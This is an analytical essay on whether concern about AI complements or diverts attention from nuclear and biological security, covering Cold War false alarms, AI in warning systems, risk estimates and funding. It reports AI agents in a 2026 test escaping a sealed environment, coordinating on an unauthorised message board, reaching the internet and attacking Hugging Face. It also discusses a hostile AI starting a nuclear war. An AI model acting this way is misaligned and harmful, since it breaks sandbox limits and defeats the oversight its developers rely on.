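Even Perimetr kept some people involved. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a few officers in a deep bunker would have had to launch the rockets that sent out the orders.

Software can also gain influence without anyone handing over the decision. Long imagines a series of changes to the Black Book, the binder of reference material that an American president would use. Officials put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. Later the software offers information that the president seems to want but hasn't asked for, and finally it recommends options with their pros and cons. Each step is potentially reasonable, but Long thinks each probably adds risk, and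 it is hard to say at which step the president would have delegated anything.

Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Strategic Foresight Group, makes a related complaint in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't* (2025). The five largest nuclear powers say they don't use AI in their launch command systems. Waslekar calls this claim "true but misleading" because they use AI to detect threats and select targets.

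### The false alarms of 1979 to 1983

People who trust human judgement and people who distrust it cite the same few incidents. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* attributes the alarm to test data that entered the live system for three minutes. NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way.

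According to Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, a military assistant phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to report 250 missiles, then again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, when another false alarm occurred.

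In that incident, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty chip had been putting 2s in place of zeros in a routine message. Two senators investigated, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains how officers recognised the error within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different figures. The senators concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated it".

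The best-known case is the Soviet alarm of September 1983, which Stanislav Petrov judged false. Satellites had reported five American missiles. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five, and technicians told him they could not find the missiles on radar. According to Chatham House, he also knew that the warning system was new and relatively untested. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles.

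These cases support keeping people in the process, but people also made many of the errors. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, attributes the 1979 and 1980 failures to faulty procedures and insufficient software checks. Staff had tested software on the same computers they used to detect real missiles. Engineers had also used the format of a real attack warning for the routine message that tested the communication lines, with zeros for the number of missiles. NORAD's command post could not see the messages NORAD was sending to the other command posts. The repairs relied partly on more automation, including programs that checked each outgoing message against the original data.

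People can easily exaggerate what any one person prevented. Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed the 1983 alarm after Petrov. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to war in June 1980.

On the other hand, a few safe outcomes are weak evidence that the safeguards are reliable. Hart and Goldwater counted four alarms between October 1979 and June 1980 that were serious enough to involve senior officials. If each had carried a hypothetical one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 66% chance of avoiding disaster all four times. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a period of serious tension. Harold Brown, then defence secretary, told Carter that more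 false alarms were possible but that "human safeguards" would stop them from leading to anything irreversible. Sagan thinks officials who talk this way have persuaded themselves that the system is foolproof.

### Whether better warning would help

Marion Messmer of Chatham House argues that AI could lower the danger by recognising patterns in sensor data faster than people can, which would give leaders more time to decide and calm a crisis. Long points out that computers already process most American warning data. He thinks AI could combine satellite and radar readings with records of past launches and intelligence on an opponent's readiness, and that the risk of a false alarm would be "likely modest" compared with the present system. He gives no error rates for AI or the present system, but he is right to compare AI with the existing software rather than with a perfect human observer.

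People need other information to catch a machine's mistake. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command received some data directly from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version, so its officers could compare the two. The Air Force later told the duty officer to make that comparison, under most conditions, before alerting the bomber crews. If officers saw only a single assessment that AI had merged from all the data, they could still reject an alarm but would lose their best reason for doing so. Human control of launch therefore protects against corrupted information only where people have an independent source. It protects much less against false reports about an opponent's intentions.

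Adding intelligence on readiness could also make a false alarm more convincing during a crisis, when it is most dangerous. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a signal is 100 times as likely during an attack as at other times. If the chance of an attack was one in a million beforehand, the signal raises it to about one in 10,000, and an officer should doubt the alarm. If the system had already put the chance at one in a thousand because the opponent's forces were on alert, the same signal would raise it to about 9%. The reasoning is correct in both cases, but the opponent may have gone on alert only out of fear.

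Faster analysis may not give the leader more time either, because armed forces that see AI as a race may use the saved minutes to act sooner. At the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 meeting, a panellist argued that slow communication through diplomats and other people helps prevent escalation.

#### How a rival would see it

Better warning systems can reassure a rival, which has an interest in the other side not making mistakes. After the 1979 false alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain reaction, a defence official would not rule it out. A warning system with fewer false alarms would reduce that danger for both countries.

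But a rival has reason to worry if the same technology can find its weapons before it launches them. Software that finds mobile launchers in satellite images, or submarines from faint sounds, might threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, whereas an infrared satellite that detects a rocket in flight does not. Some participants at the Federation's meeting worried about such software because it feeds the fear of being disarmed. Governments can't easily show a rival that their software only detects launches, because image analysis serves both purposes and the software is secret.

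*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that the dangers of AI could make decision-makers more cautious about where they use it. The paper also acknowledges that there is little evidence for choosing between this hopeful account and gloomier ones.

### Maintenance, treaties and calmer advice

The most persuasive benefits are in less dramatic work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands*, expects AI to monitor the health of command systems continuously during a crisis, although it warns that AI could draw disastrous conclusions from erroneous information. Long suggests using AI to predict when equipment will need repair, update software and cryptographic keys, and reroute orders if an attack damages communications. Leaders who trusted their communications to survive would have less reason to launch early.

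Long also thinks machine learning may help planners avoid errors like the one that led American forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. He judges that using it in targeting has not produced risky results so far.

AI could also help arms control. Messmer mentions treaty verification as a promising use, and the Federation lists sorting satellite images among the lower-risk applications. An analyst with good software could check many more sites for new silos or missing launchers. But software can't get inspectors into a closed base or count warheads hidden inside a missile. Governments also still have to agree on what to verify, and New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has no successor.

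Some people also hope that AI will give leaders calmer advice than frightened officials would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* acknowledges that advanced AI might suffer less from the emotions and mental limits that lead people to misjudge one another. But it also cites the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks a machine built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes during the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Researchers have begun to measure how AI models behave in simulated crises, which provides better evidence than either expectation.

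### Outbreaks and vaccines

Supporters of AI in biological defence argue that it could speed up both the detection of outbreaks and the development of vaccines and treatments. Software can search news reports, clinic records and travel data for signs of unusual illness before any health ministry announces it. Once scientists have a pathogen's genetic sequence, AI can predict the shapes of its proteins and suggest vaccines, antibodies or existing drugs to test. Early action matters because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, health officials who respond ten days sooner face a quarter as many. These tools would also help against natural diseases, so they would be worth having even if nobody ever used AI to make a weapon.

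COVID-19 shows both the promise and the limits of using AI against outbreaks. At the end of December 2019, software run by the Canadian company BlueDot picked up the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, but local doctors had already noticed it, and many governments took weeks to respond. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after large trials. AI that shortened only the design stage would have saved almost no time. To help more, it would have to improve the choice of vaccine candidates, speed up trials and manufacturing, or help companies prepare vaccines before an outbreak.

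Even in the fictional pandemic that NTI presented in Munich, the AI-assisted vaccine came too late to prevent mass deaths. AI also can't analyse samples that nobody collects, so the American cuts to disease monitoring reduce how much it could help. Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends on these practical limits as well as on how much it helps people in the laboratory, which the uplift trials measure.

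### Asking for stronger evidence

Another group doubts that the most extreme claims about AI are ready to guide policy. A commentator in Homeland Security Newswire (*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*) objects that once human extinction enters a calculation, almost any sacrifice seems justified to avoid it, however unlikely it is. The commentator holds up as a model the work of Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and other physicists, who in 1942 checked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, as they feared. They calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first nuclear test went ahead three years later. The commentator wants similar scrutiny of a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

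Matias (2026) argues in *Strange Stability* that nuclear insiders could make "stability" mean whatever they needed it to mean, and suspects that people in the AI industry could do the same with "safety" and "alignment". When insiders ask for trust, Matias would ask how they got their position and who benefits from their claims.

The comparison with 1942 is limited because Bethe and his colleagues knew the relevant physics well enough to calculate an answer, while nobody has equations for how a government will behave when its warning software is wrong. Waiting for proof would mean waiting for a nuclear crisis. Reassuring claims need evidence too, including Singer's prediction that no government is likely to delegate a launch. The demand for evidence is also a weaker objection to warnings about deepfakes or faulty software than to warnings about superintelligence, because deepfakes and faulty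 software already exist and people can test them.

Participants at the Federation's meeting preferred to judge each use separately, asking which system would do which job and what people would still do. The Federation suggests using AI first for maintenance, logistics and similar work, and requiring new tests and authorisation before any of those tools is used in decisions. A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, also treats people as a source of error. It asks nuclear-armed states to give leaders more time to check information and to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States would have to end the president's sole authority to order their use in order to comply.

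## The view that concern about AI draws attention away from nuclear and biological threats

The diversion claim began as an objection to the word "priority" in the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, because making one thing a priority means ranking it above others. Richards and colleagues, four AI researchers including a vice president at Google, accepted that some research on extinction from AI was worthwhile but denied that the danger ranked alongside nuclear war and pandemics.

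Like the commentator in Homeland Security Newswire, Richards and colleagues object to the idea that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies a large effort. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that hell would be so terrible that believing in God is the only rational bet. If one outcome is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else, so nobody can rank real problems that way. An asteroid could kill everyone, yet governments spend little on stopping one because an impact is improbable and the money has better uses. This is a good objection to people who won't estimate the probability of extinction, but not to someone who puts it at one in ten.

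In August 2023, the neuroscientist Cerf and the management professor Waytz called public warnings about AI a "red herring" in *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans*. They took the dangers of AI seriously, but thought the warnings hid how good people already are at causing the same harms. Their evidence on nuclear war came from war games in which senior leaders handled crises involving weapons of mass destruction. The leaders showed an alarming tendency to start catastrophic attacks, while AI usually made the choice that people reached after thinking for longer. Cerf was studying whether a "digital twin", software that imitates a leader's reasoning under calmer conditions, could help with nuclear decisions.

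People are more likely than machines to start a nuclear war, but that is close to true by definition while only people can order one. Comparing people with machines also misses the compounding argument, which concerns people whom software misleads or rushes. Cerf and Waytz give no figures for the war games. They support the distraction claim with research on a "finite pool of attention", without testing whether it applies to AI and nuclear war. The article discloses that Waytz had consulted for Google on its chatbot. The remedy Cerf and Waytz propose would bring AI closer to nuclear decisions, which many others who complain of distraction would regard as the danger.

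The following year, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation published *Today's AI Threat*, which objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It argues that the comparison could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race.

### Autumn 2026

For three years critics had argued mostly against a forecast, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their software had broken into other organisations' networks during testing. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and a former colleague, Evan Hubinger, agreed and put the odds of extinction from AI above 10%. *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that both companies had paused some training while they investigated such behaviour. By then it was harder to dismiss fear of runaway AI as advertising.

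The diversion claim reappeared almost immediately in Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, published in The Intercept on 28 September. Biddle describes the industry, politicians and the media as "transfixed" by whether rogue AI will end humanity, while few put the question to the Defense Department. Biddle finds the popular scenarios vague, such as a novel bioweapon or thousands of AI agents hacking vital infrastructure at once, and contrasts them with a real chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

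Biddle argues that people worry about the wrong AI danger and should scrutinize military AI more, but does not claim that arms control lost anything to AI. The argument also favors only nuclear danger, since Biddle lists the engineered pathogen among the fuzzy doomsdays. Biddle's ship case is vague too. Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, but that would have required the boarding to lead to a war with China, a nuclear exchange and the deaths of all the survivors.

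The October 2026 column *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back*, reposted by the Rim Country Gazette, makes a subtler argument. People who want to control AI often cite nuclear arms control as proof that it can be done. Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for an international AI treaty with inspections on that model. The columnist objects that the analogy treats nuclear danger as a past problem that was solved. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had used it this way in a 2023 blog post on AI, writing that the non-proliferation system, for all its faults, had prevented the all-out nuclear war his generation feared (Fortune, 2023).

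If people are neglecting nuclear danger, they are doing so at a bad time, because the threat remains. The columnist points to Putin's threats to use a smaller "tactical" weapon in Ukraine and Trump's threats against Iran. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, says in an article from the Carnegie Corporation of New York that the United States and Russia have no major limits on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in about 50 years.

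But the columnist ends by blaming a generation of unserious politicians for neglecting nuclear weapons, AI and climate change alike. If that is the cause, concern about AI has not drawn attention away from nuclear policy, and politicians who lost interest in AI would not pay more attention to nuclear weapons.

### Four things that AI might take

The claim that concern about AI distracts from nuclear and biological threats can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The table lists what each version predicts.

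| What AI might take | What should happen if it does | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | People who grow more worried about AI grow less worried about nuclear war or pandemics, and coverage of those threats dips when AI dominates the news | Both worries rise together, or nuclear coverage follows nuclear events whatever happens in AI |
| Money and careers | Funders cut nuclear or biological grants as they open AI programmes and give AI as the reason; specialists leave for work on AI risk | The cuts came before the AI money, or funders with no interest in AI made similar ones |
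| Legislative time | Hearings, bills and negotiations on the older threats become rarer when lawmakers take up AI | There were hardly any before, or laws on AI themselves deal with nuclear and biological threats |
| The focus of work on AI and nuclear weapons | Studies and agreements about machines launching missiles push out work on arms racing, misjudgement and faster weapons | The same funders and officials cover both, or the launch studies also teach something about the likelier dangers |

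According to an article in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Next Nuclear Age*, the nuclear threat has been largely absent from public consciousness since the Soviet Union collapsed. Low public interest in 2026 therefore doesn't show that AI has diverted attention from nuclear weapons. Supporting that claim would require evidence that interest in nuclear weapons began to fall when interest in AI rose, or at least that it failed to rise as expected after a year of nuclear threats and lapsed treaties.

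Examples from the press point both ways. In July 2026 the New Statesman published *The new nuclear terror* (Stallard, 2026), a long article on the return of the arms race and the American fear in 2022 that Putin was about to use a nuclear weapon. In September *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), in The Spectator Australia, made the opposite complaint to Biddle's. It described a Russian drone that had picked its own target at a Ukrainian petrol station and killed three people. The story got a few paragraphs in a few places, while an admittedly unscientific count in the article found 156 mainstream media articles on hosepipe bans that weekend. Such examples are weak evidence, because people worried about almost any danger could find a similar weekend.

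Money is easier to trace, but a foundation can cut its nuclear grants for reasons unrelated to AI. Career changes can also have other causes. A physicist who leaves arms control for a safety job because AI seems more dangerous fits the critics' idea of diversion, but one who leaves because an AI company pays three times as much is drawn by the industry's profits, which would exist even if nobody feared AI.

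Concern about AI had little congressional attention to divert from nuclear strategy. According to The Progressive's *Scrap Nukes Before Our Luck Runs Out* (2026), lawmakers have not held hearings directly examining the risks and assumptions of nuclear deterrence in decades. The Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees review nuclear programmes every year but rarely question the strategy, and they don't look at false alarms or at how AI might undermine deterrence. AI could still have drawn attention away from new hearings that Congress might otherwise have held. The end of New START was an obvious occasion to re-examine nuclear strategy, but the bills that made news later that year were about an AI "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence. However, Congress had ignored the subject for decades and would probably have ignored it in 2026 even without the concern about AI.

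#### The wrong AI danger

Peter W. Singer makes the most specific accusation in a commentary for AI Frontiers, arguing that too much effort goes into the danger of a machine deciding to launch nuclear weapons. He thinks this is the least likely danger, because no government will allow it, and that arms racing, misjudgement and hypersonic weapons get too little attention. A widely reported King's College London study, in which language models used nuclear weapons in most simulated crises, is by his count one of scores of such projects. Funders including the Pentagon, Anthropic and the MacArthur Foundation have put millions of dollars into them. Diplomats have taken up the same fear at the UN and at summits between the United States and China.

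Some reporting supports the view that worry about machines launching nuclear weapons is misplaced. The journalist Joshua Keating said on a Lawfare podcast that several former heads of Strategic Command were adamant about keeping a human in the loop, and that the real issue was AI's spread into the rest of the nuclear system.

Singer has weaker evidence that concern about AI crowds out work on other nuclear risks. The commentary includes a count of studies about machines and launches but no count of studies about hypersonic weapons or arms racing, and the Pentagon and the big foundations fund plenty of work on both. Singer also attributes the Doomsday Clock's move in January 2026 to fear of AI in nuclear decisions, although AI was only one of several dangers that the Bulletin's board cited. And a study of what a language model recommends in a simulated crisis is relevant to decision support,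 because an official who asks a chatbot for advice will get a similar recommendation.

Gates made a similar complaint in a September 2026 NBC interview, worrying that the ultimate doomsday scenario was "kind of distracting people" from what he sees as the urgent problem, bad people using AI. He added that incidents of AI escaping control had at least made people pay attention. Gates, Biddle and Singer all think that talk of runaway machines draws attention away from a more pressing danger, but each names a different one: bioterrorism, chatbots in the Pentagon, and weapons that shorten warning time. Together, their views would support moving money away from research on runaway AI but give a funder little guidance on where to send it.

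### Whether a shift would be a mistake

Even if AI has taken money and expertise from nuclear work, that is a loss only if nuclear work was the better use of them. Many people who moved from nuclear to AI risk did so because they thought AI was the larger danger.

Vasco Grilo, a contractor for a charity that plans how to feed people after disasters, made this case with numbers, writing in a personal capacity and using forecasts from early 2024. Grilo estimated a chance of about 6 in a trillion that nuclear war will cause human extinction in any one year between 2025 and 2050. The calculation starts from a forecast on the prediction website Metaculus, which gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack before 2050, or about 1.31% a year. A simulation of how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere then gave a 4.2% chance that an attack would leave the world unable to grow enough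 food. Grilo assumed a one-in-a-million chance that people would die out as a result.

These multiply to about 5.5 in 10 billion a year. A separate estimate, based on deaths in past wars, was thousands of times lower. Grilo took the square root of the two estimates' product, which gives the 6 in a trillion.

Grilo guessed that AI has a 0.001% chance of causing extinction each year, about 1.7 million times his estimate for nuclear war. The world was also spending roughly 35 times as much on nuclear risk as on AI safety. Grilo concluded that donors who want to prevent extinction should choose AI, although the best grants in the two areas probably differ in value by far less than these ratios imply.

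The one-in-a-million figure looks too low. It comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, so it is the chance of extinction in an ordinary year, not in a year of worldwide famine under a darkened sky. Luke Oman, a co-author of a well-known study of nuclear winter, has guessed that the chance is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 for a war that produced more soot. But even with Oman's higher figure and no averaging, nuclear extinction would have an annual chance of about 5.5 in 100 million, still around 180 times below Grilo's guess for AI. Errors in the nuclear estimate are therefore fairly unlikely to change Grilo's ranking. The AI figure is less secure, because Grilo started from the same mammal lifespan and raised the result tenfold on judgement.

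#### Extinction and mass death

Grilo's figure is the chance of human extinction, so it leaves out wars that kill a billion people but not everyone. The same inputs, a 1.31% annual chance of attack and a 4.2% chance of a world food shortage, also put the chance of a nuclear war followed by global famine at about 0.055% a year, or one in 1,800.

The death toll of a nuclear war is disputed. The Common Dreams op-ed *We Should All Be Worried* puts the toll of a large war between the United States and Russia at 6 billion within two years. Grilo expects stored food, new crops and foreign aid to prevent many more deaths than the models behind such figures assume. The table uses 6 billion as a high figure and an invented 1 billion as a lower one, and compares them with extinction from AI under two estimates of its probability. The second estimate spreads a 10% chance, near the bottom of Hubinger's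 range, evenly over ten years.

| Danger | Annual chance | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war and famine, lower toll | 0.055% | 1 billion | about 550,000 |
| Nuclear war and famine, higher toll | 0.055% | 6 billion | about 3.3 million |
| Extinction from AI, Grilo's guess | 0.001% | 8 billion | 80,000 |
| Extinction from AI, 10% over ten years | 1.05% | 8 billion | about 84 million |

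By Grilo's own odds, nuclear war would kill more living people on average than extinction from AI if the famine killed more than about 145 million. If people who would never be born also count, AI has the larger expected toll, because extinction would end all future generations and a terrible war probably wouldn't. By Hubinger's odds, AI's expected toll is far larger whether or not future people count. The argument for moving money therefore depends mainly on the probability of extinction from AI, on which the two estimates differ a thousandfold, and on how much weight to give future people.

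The table also leaves out AI disasters that fall short of extinction, which are what Gates has in mind. In late September 2026 he called AI the most dangerous thing that people had ever gone near and added, "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing." His reason, according to Osmonbekov's report, was that he thinks AI can already empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions, and that small groups can now do what once took a state. Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, quotes his qualification that it is "pretty hard to get to 100%". Because Gates was talking about mass death and Grilo about extinction, Gates's warning does not support Grilo's ranking.

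Gates's remark is hard to defend as a comparison of severity. The large war that the Common Dreams op-ed describes would kill more than 100 million people in each country within hours or days, before any famine. The remark is more plausible as a point about access, since a great many people have a chatbot but only nine governments have nuclear weapons. But Gates gave no probability, and the uplift trials are the evidence on whether AI helps an ordinary person that much.

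Nuclear danger is also concentrated in crises. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture slides, cites President Kennedy's guess of a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in 1962 and a 2022 American estimate of a 50% chance that Putin would use a nuclear weapon if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. A field that lost its specialists in quiet years could not rehire them in the week of a crisis, and an average annual risk does not reflect this problem.

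Grilo does not recommend abandoning nuclear work, but would judge it by the ordinary standard of lives saved for the money. Even after cutting another group's estimate by 99%, Grilo estimates that lobbying for limits on nuclear arsenals is about 50 times as cost-effective as the charities that the evaluator GiveWell ranks highest. A donor who cares only about extinction has a reason to leave nuclear work for AI, but one who wants to prevent deaths among people now alive could fund both, and would do better to take the money for AI from almost anything other than nuclear work. Governments are closer to the second donor because they have a duty to their current citizens, and Grilo's calculation gives Congress no reason to keep skipping hearings on deterrence.

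Anyone Gates persuades would move effort towards stopping engineered pandemics, one of the two older threats that concern about AI supposedly draws attention from. If the money came from arms control, biosecurity would gain funding that nuclear work lost.

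## The view that AI governance strengthens nuclear and biological security

People can accept that AI gets more attention than the older threats and still expect concern about AI to help with them. Nikolić Hughes (2026), in *In the Age of AI, Nuclear Weapons Abolition Is a Renewed Imperative*, was surprised that September by how much more notice the warnings about AI were getting than nuclear war, a danger people have lived with for decades. But the article, published in The Nation, presents AI as a new reason to get rid of nuclear weapons, without arguing that readers should worry less about AI.

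Nikolić Hughes notes that accounts of how AI might destroy humanity often leave out nuclear weapons, although starting a nuclear war could be simpler for a hostile AI than the alternatives. AI agents have already entered systems they weren't meant to enter. One launch could lead to a full exchange, because states that keep missiles on high alert may fire back as soon as they detect an attack. So as long as nuclear weapons exist, a break-in by an AI could be enough to start a nuclear war.

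The main evidence that AI agents could break into nuclear systems is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents in what it believed was a sealed environment. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a way onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. The attack is weak evidence that software could defeat missile launch systems, which armed forces design to reject unauthorised orders. An intruder would need much less skill to corrupt warning data. That possibility supports taking missiles off high alert, though it is a weaker argument for abolishing them.

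### An opening for older campaigns

The Vatican meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders took place the same month. More than 200 people spent three days at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome, discussing AI and nuclear war together. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) also lists AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the participants, along with nuclear specialists from more than 30 institutions. Pope Leo XIV had published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI, two months earlier.

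Participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also known as the Rome Declaration. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and for nuclear states to review how AI could manipulate their forces. It also says nobody should start fully automated AI self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it. Many of its other demands would have been familiar in the 1980s: lower alert levels, longer decision times, a move away from launch on warning, stronger crisis communications, and negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed period.

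So a meeting about AI produced support for an old nuclear programme, as complementarity predicts. It is harder to say how much AI contributed. A year earlier, the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) had brought about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts to Chicago to discuss preventing nuclear war, and they too called for talks on military AI. Attendance more than doubled at the later meeting, where AI was a main topic alongside nuclear weapons, but the papal setting and the new encyclical must have helped.

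Other nuclear campaigners have taken the same opportunity. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) set up a working group on AI in October 2025, then went to Castel Gandolfo to argue for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons and for a permanent "firewall" between AI and nuclear weapon systems. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that speakers also raised AI at a meeting before the treaty's first review conference.

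Most of these campaigners cared about nuclear weapons before they cared about AI. Their statements show that AI gives them a new way to be heard, but are weaker evidence that it has won them new supporters. The AI company staff at Castel Gandolfo are closer to being a new audience. But when more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders published an appeal two weeks later, they asked for help pacing automated AI research.

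### Remedies that work whatever the cause

Another argument for complementarity, which doesn't depend on persuading anyone, is that several measures that would protect people from AI's effects would also protect them if AI had no effect.

| Measure | Dangers without AI | Dangers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | A buyer finds a dangerous sequence in published research | A chatbot guides the buyer to it |
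| Human control of launch | A faulty chip produces a false alarm | A model misreads sensor data as an attack |
| Crisis hotlines | One side mistakes an exercise for preparation | A fake video shows an order to attack |
| Outbreak surveillance | A natural epidemic, or a leak from a laboratory | A pathogen that someone designed with AI |

Surveillance is the clearest case. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes a proposed Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for biological agents that are becoming more common. Its staff would not need to know in advance which pathogen to look for or whether AI had helped make it.

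The overlap has limits. DNA suppliers that check orders against known pathogens may miss a dangerous sequence that resembles none of them, and an AI design tool might produce one. Hotlines between governments also need better ways to verify callers now that software can imitate a leader's voice.

Shared measures are a good choice for a government that is unsure how much AI matters. In the earlier invented case, AI raises the annual chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.3%. Removing half of AI's contribution would lower the chance to 1.15%, while cutting risk from all sources by 15% would lower it to about 1.1%. If AI turned out to add nothing, the AI-only measure would achieve nothing, but the shared measure would still lower the chance from 1% to 0.85%.

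When a policy addresses both AI risk and nuclear or biological risk, AI governance has strengthened nuclear or biological security only if concern about AI led the government to adopt the policy, or to adopt it sooner. But the overlap makes a mistake about priorities less harmful, because money moved to an AI programme may still pay for DNA screening.

### Whether the money has to come from somewhere else

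The diversion claim assumes that spending on preventing catastrophes is fixed. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley think governments should spend far more in total on reducing the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI, based on the same cost-benefit methods that American agencies use for road safety.

Shulman and Thornley avoid longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is especially important. A government that treated the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. So they count mainly deaths in the next decade.

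They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance over the century of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

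Next they estimate the cost of a package of measures that they expect to lower the chance of such a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's chance of dying, if at least 5 billion of 9 billion people would be killed | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average, in a population of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life, the Transportation Department's lowest figure | $1.27 trillion |
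| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package | under $400 billion |

They chose cautious inputs. If they instead use the department's main figure for the value of a life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point reduction, which they think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The argument depends mostly on the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. On their cautious inputs, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the total. If AI had no chance of killing 5 billion people, the other two dangers would still pose a risk of about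 0.8% a decade, and the package would have to remove about a thirteenth of that to break even. That is harder but not absurd, so the argument doesn't fail without the AI estimate.

About $300 billion of the $320 billion they itemise is for biology, mostly for vaccines, protective equipment and the observatory. They allow up to $10 billion each for nuclear measures and for AI safety and governance. Under the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion of nuclear work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe over the decade by about one in 65,000. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how well individual nuclear measures would work.

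If this argument is right, a government shouldn't have to choose between these dangers, because it should fund every measure that is worth more than it costs. A foundation with a set annual budget can't do that, so its spending on AI risk could still divert money from nuclear and biological security. The argument also concerns what governments ought to spend, which may differ from what they do spend. The largest item in the package comes from the Biden administration's request for $88.2 billion over five years, and such a request needs approval from Congress.

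### Attention to the AI part only

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that AI governance will strengthen nuclear and biological security, because politicians who worry about AI may fund only the parts of arms control and biosecurity that involve AI.

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls the agreement between the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons a valuable first step, but sees only modest progress. The promise was easy for Washington, at least, to make, because Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon gives AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. A promise of human control also doesn't stop a government from building more nuclear weapons. Truthout's *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (2026) reports that spending on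 them grew by nearly 20% in 2025.

*Disarmament by Replacement* (Williams, 2026) argues that the nuclear order lacks tools for emerging technologies, particularly AI, and that this is a more basic problem than the slow pace of disarmament. Governments have almost never given up weapons they still valued, but they have given up weapons once something else did the job better. On this view, people who study AI and nuclear weapons together are working on a problem that arms control has neglected. The argument is less reassuring for people who see disarmament as a goal in itself, because the replacement might be dangerous too.

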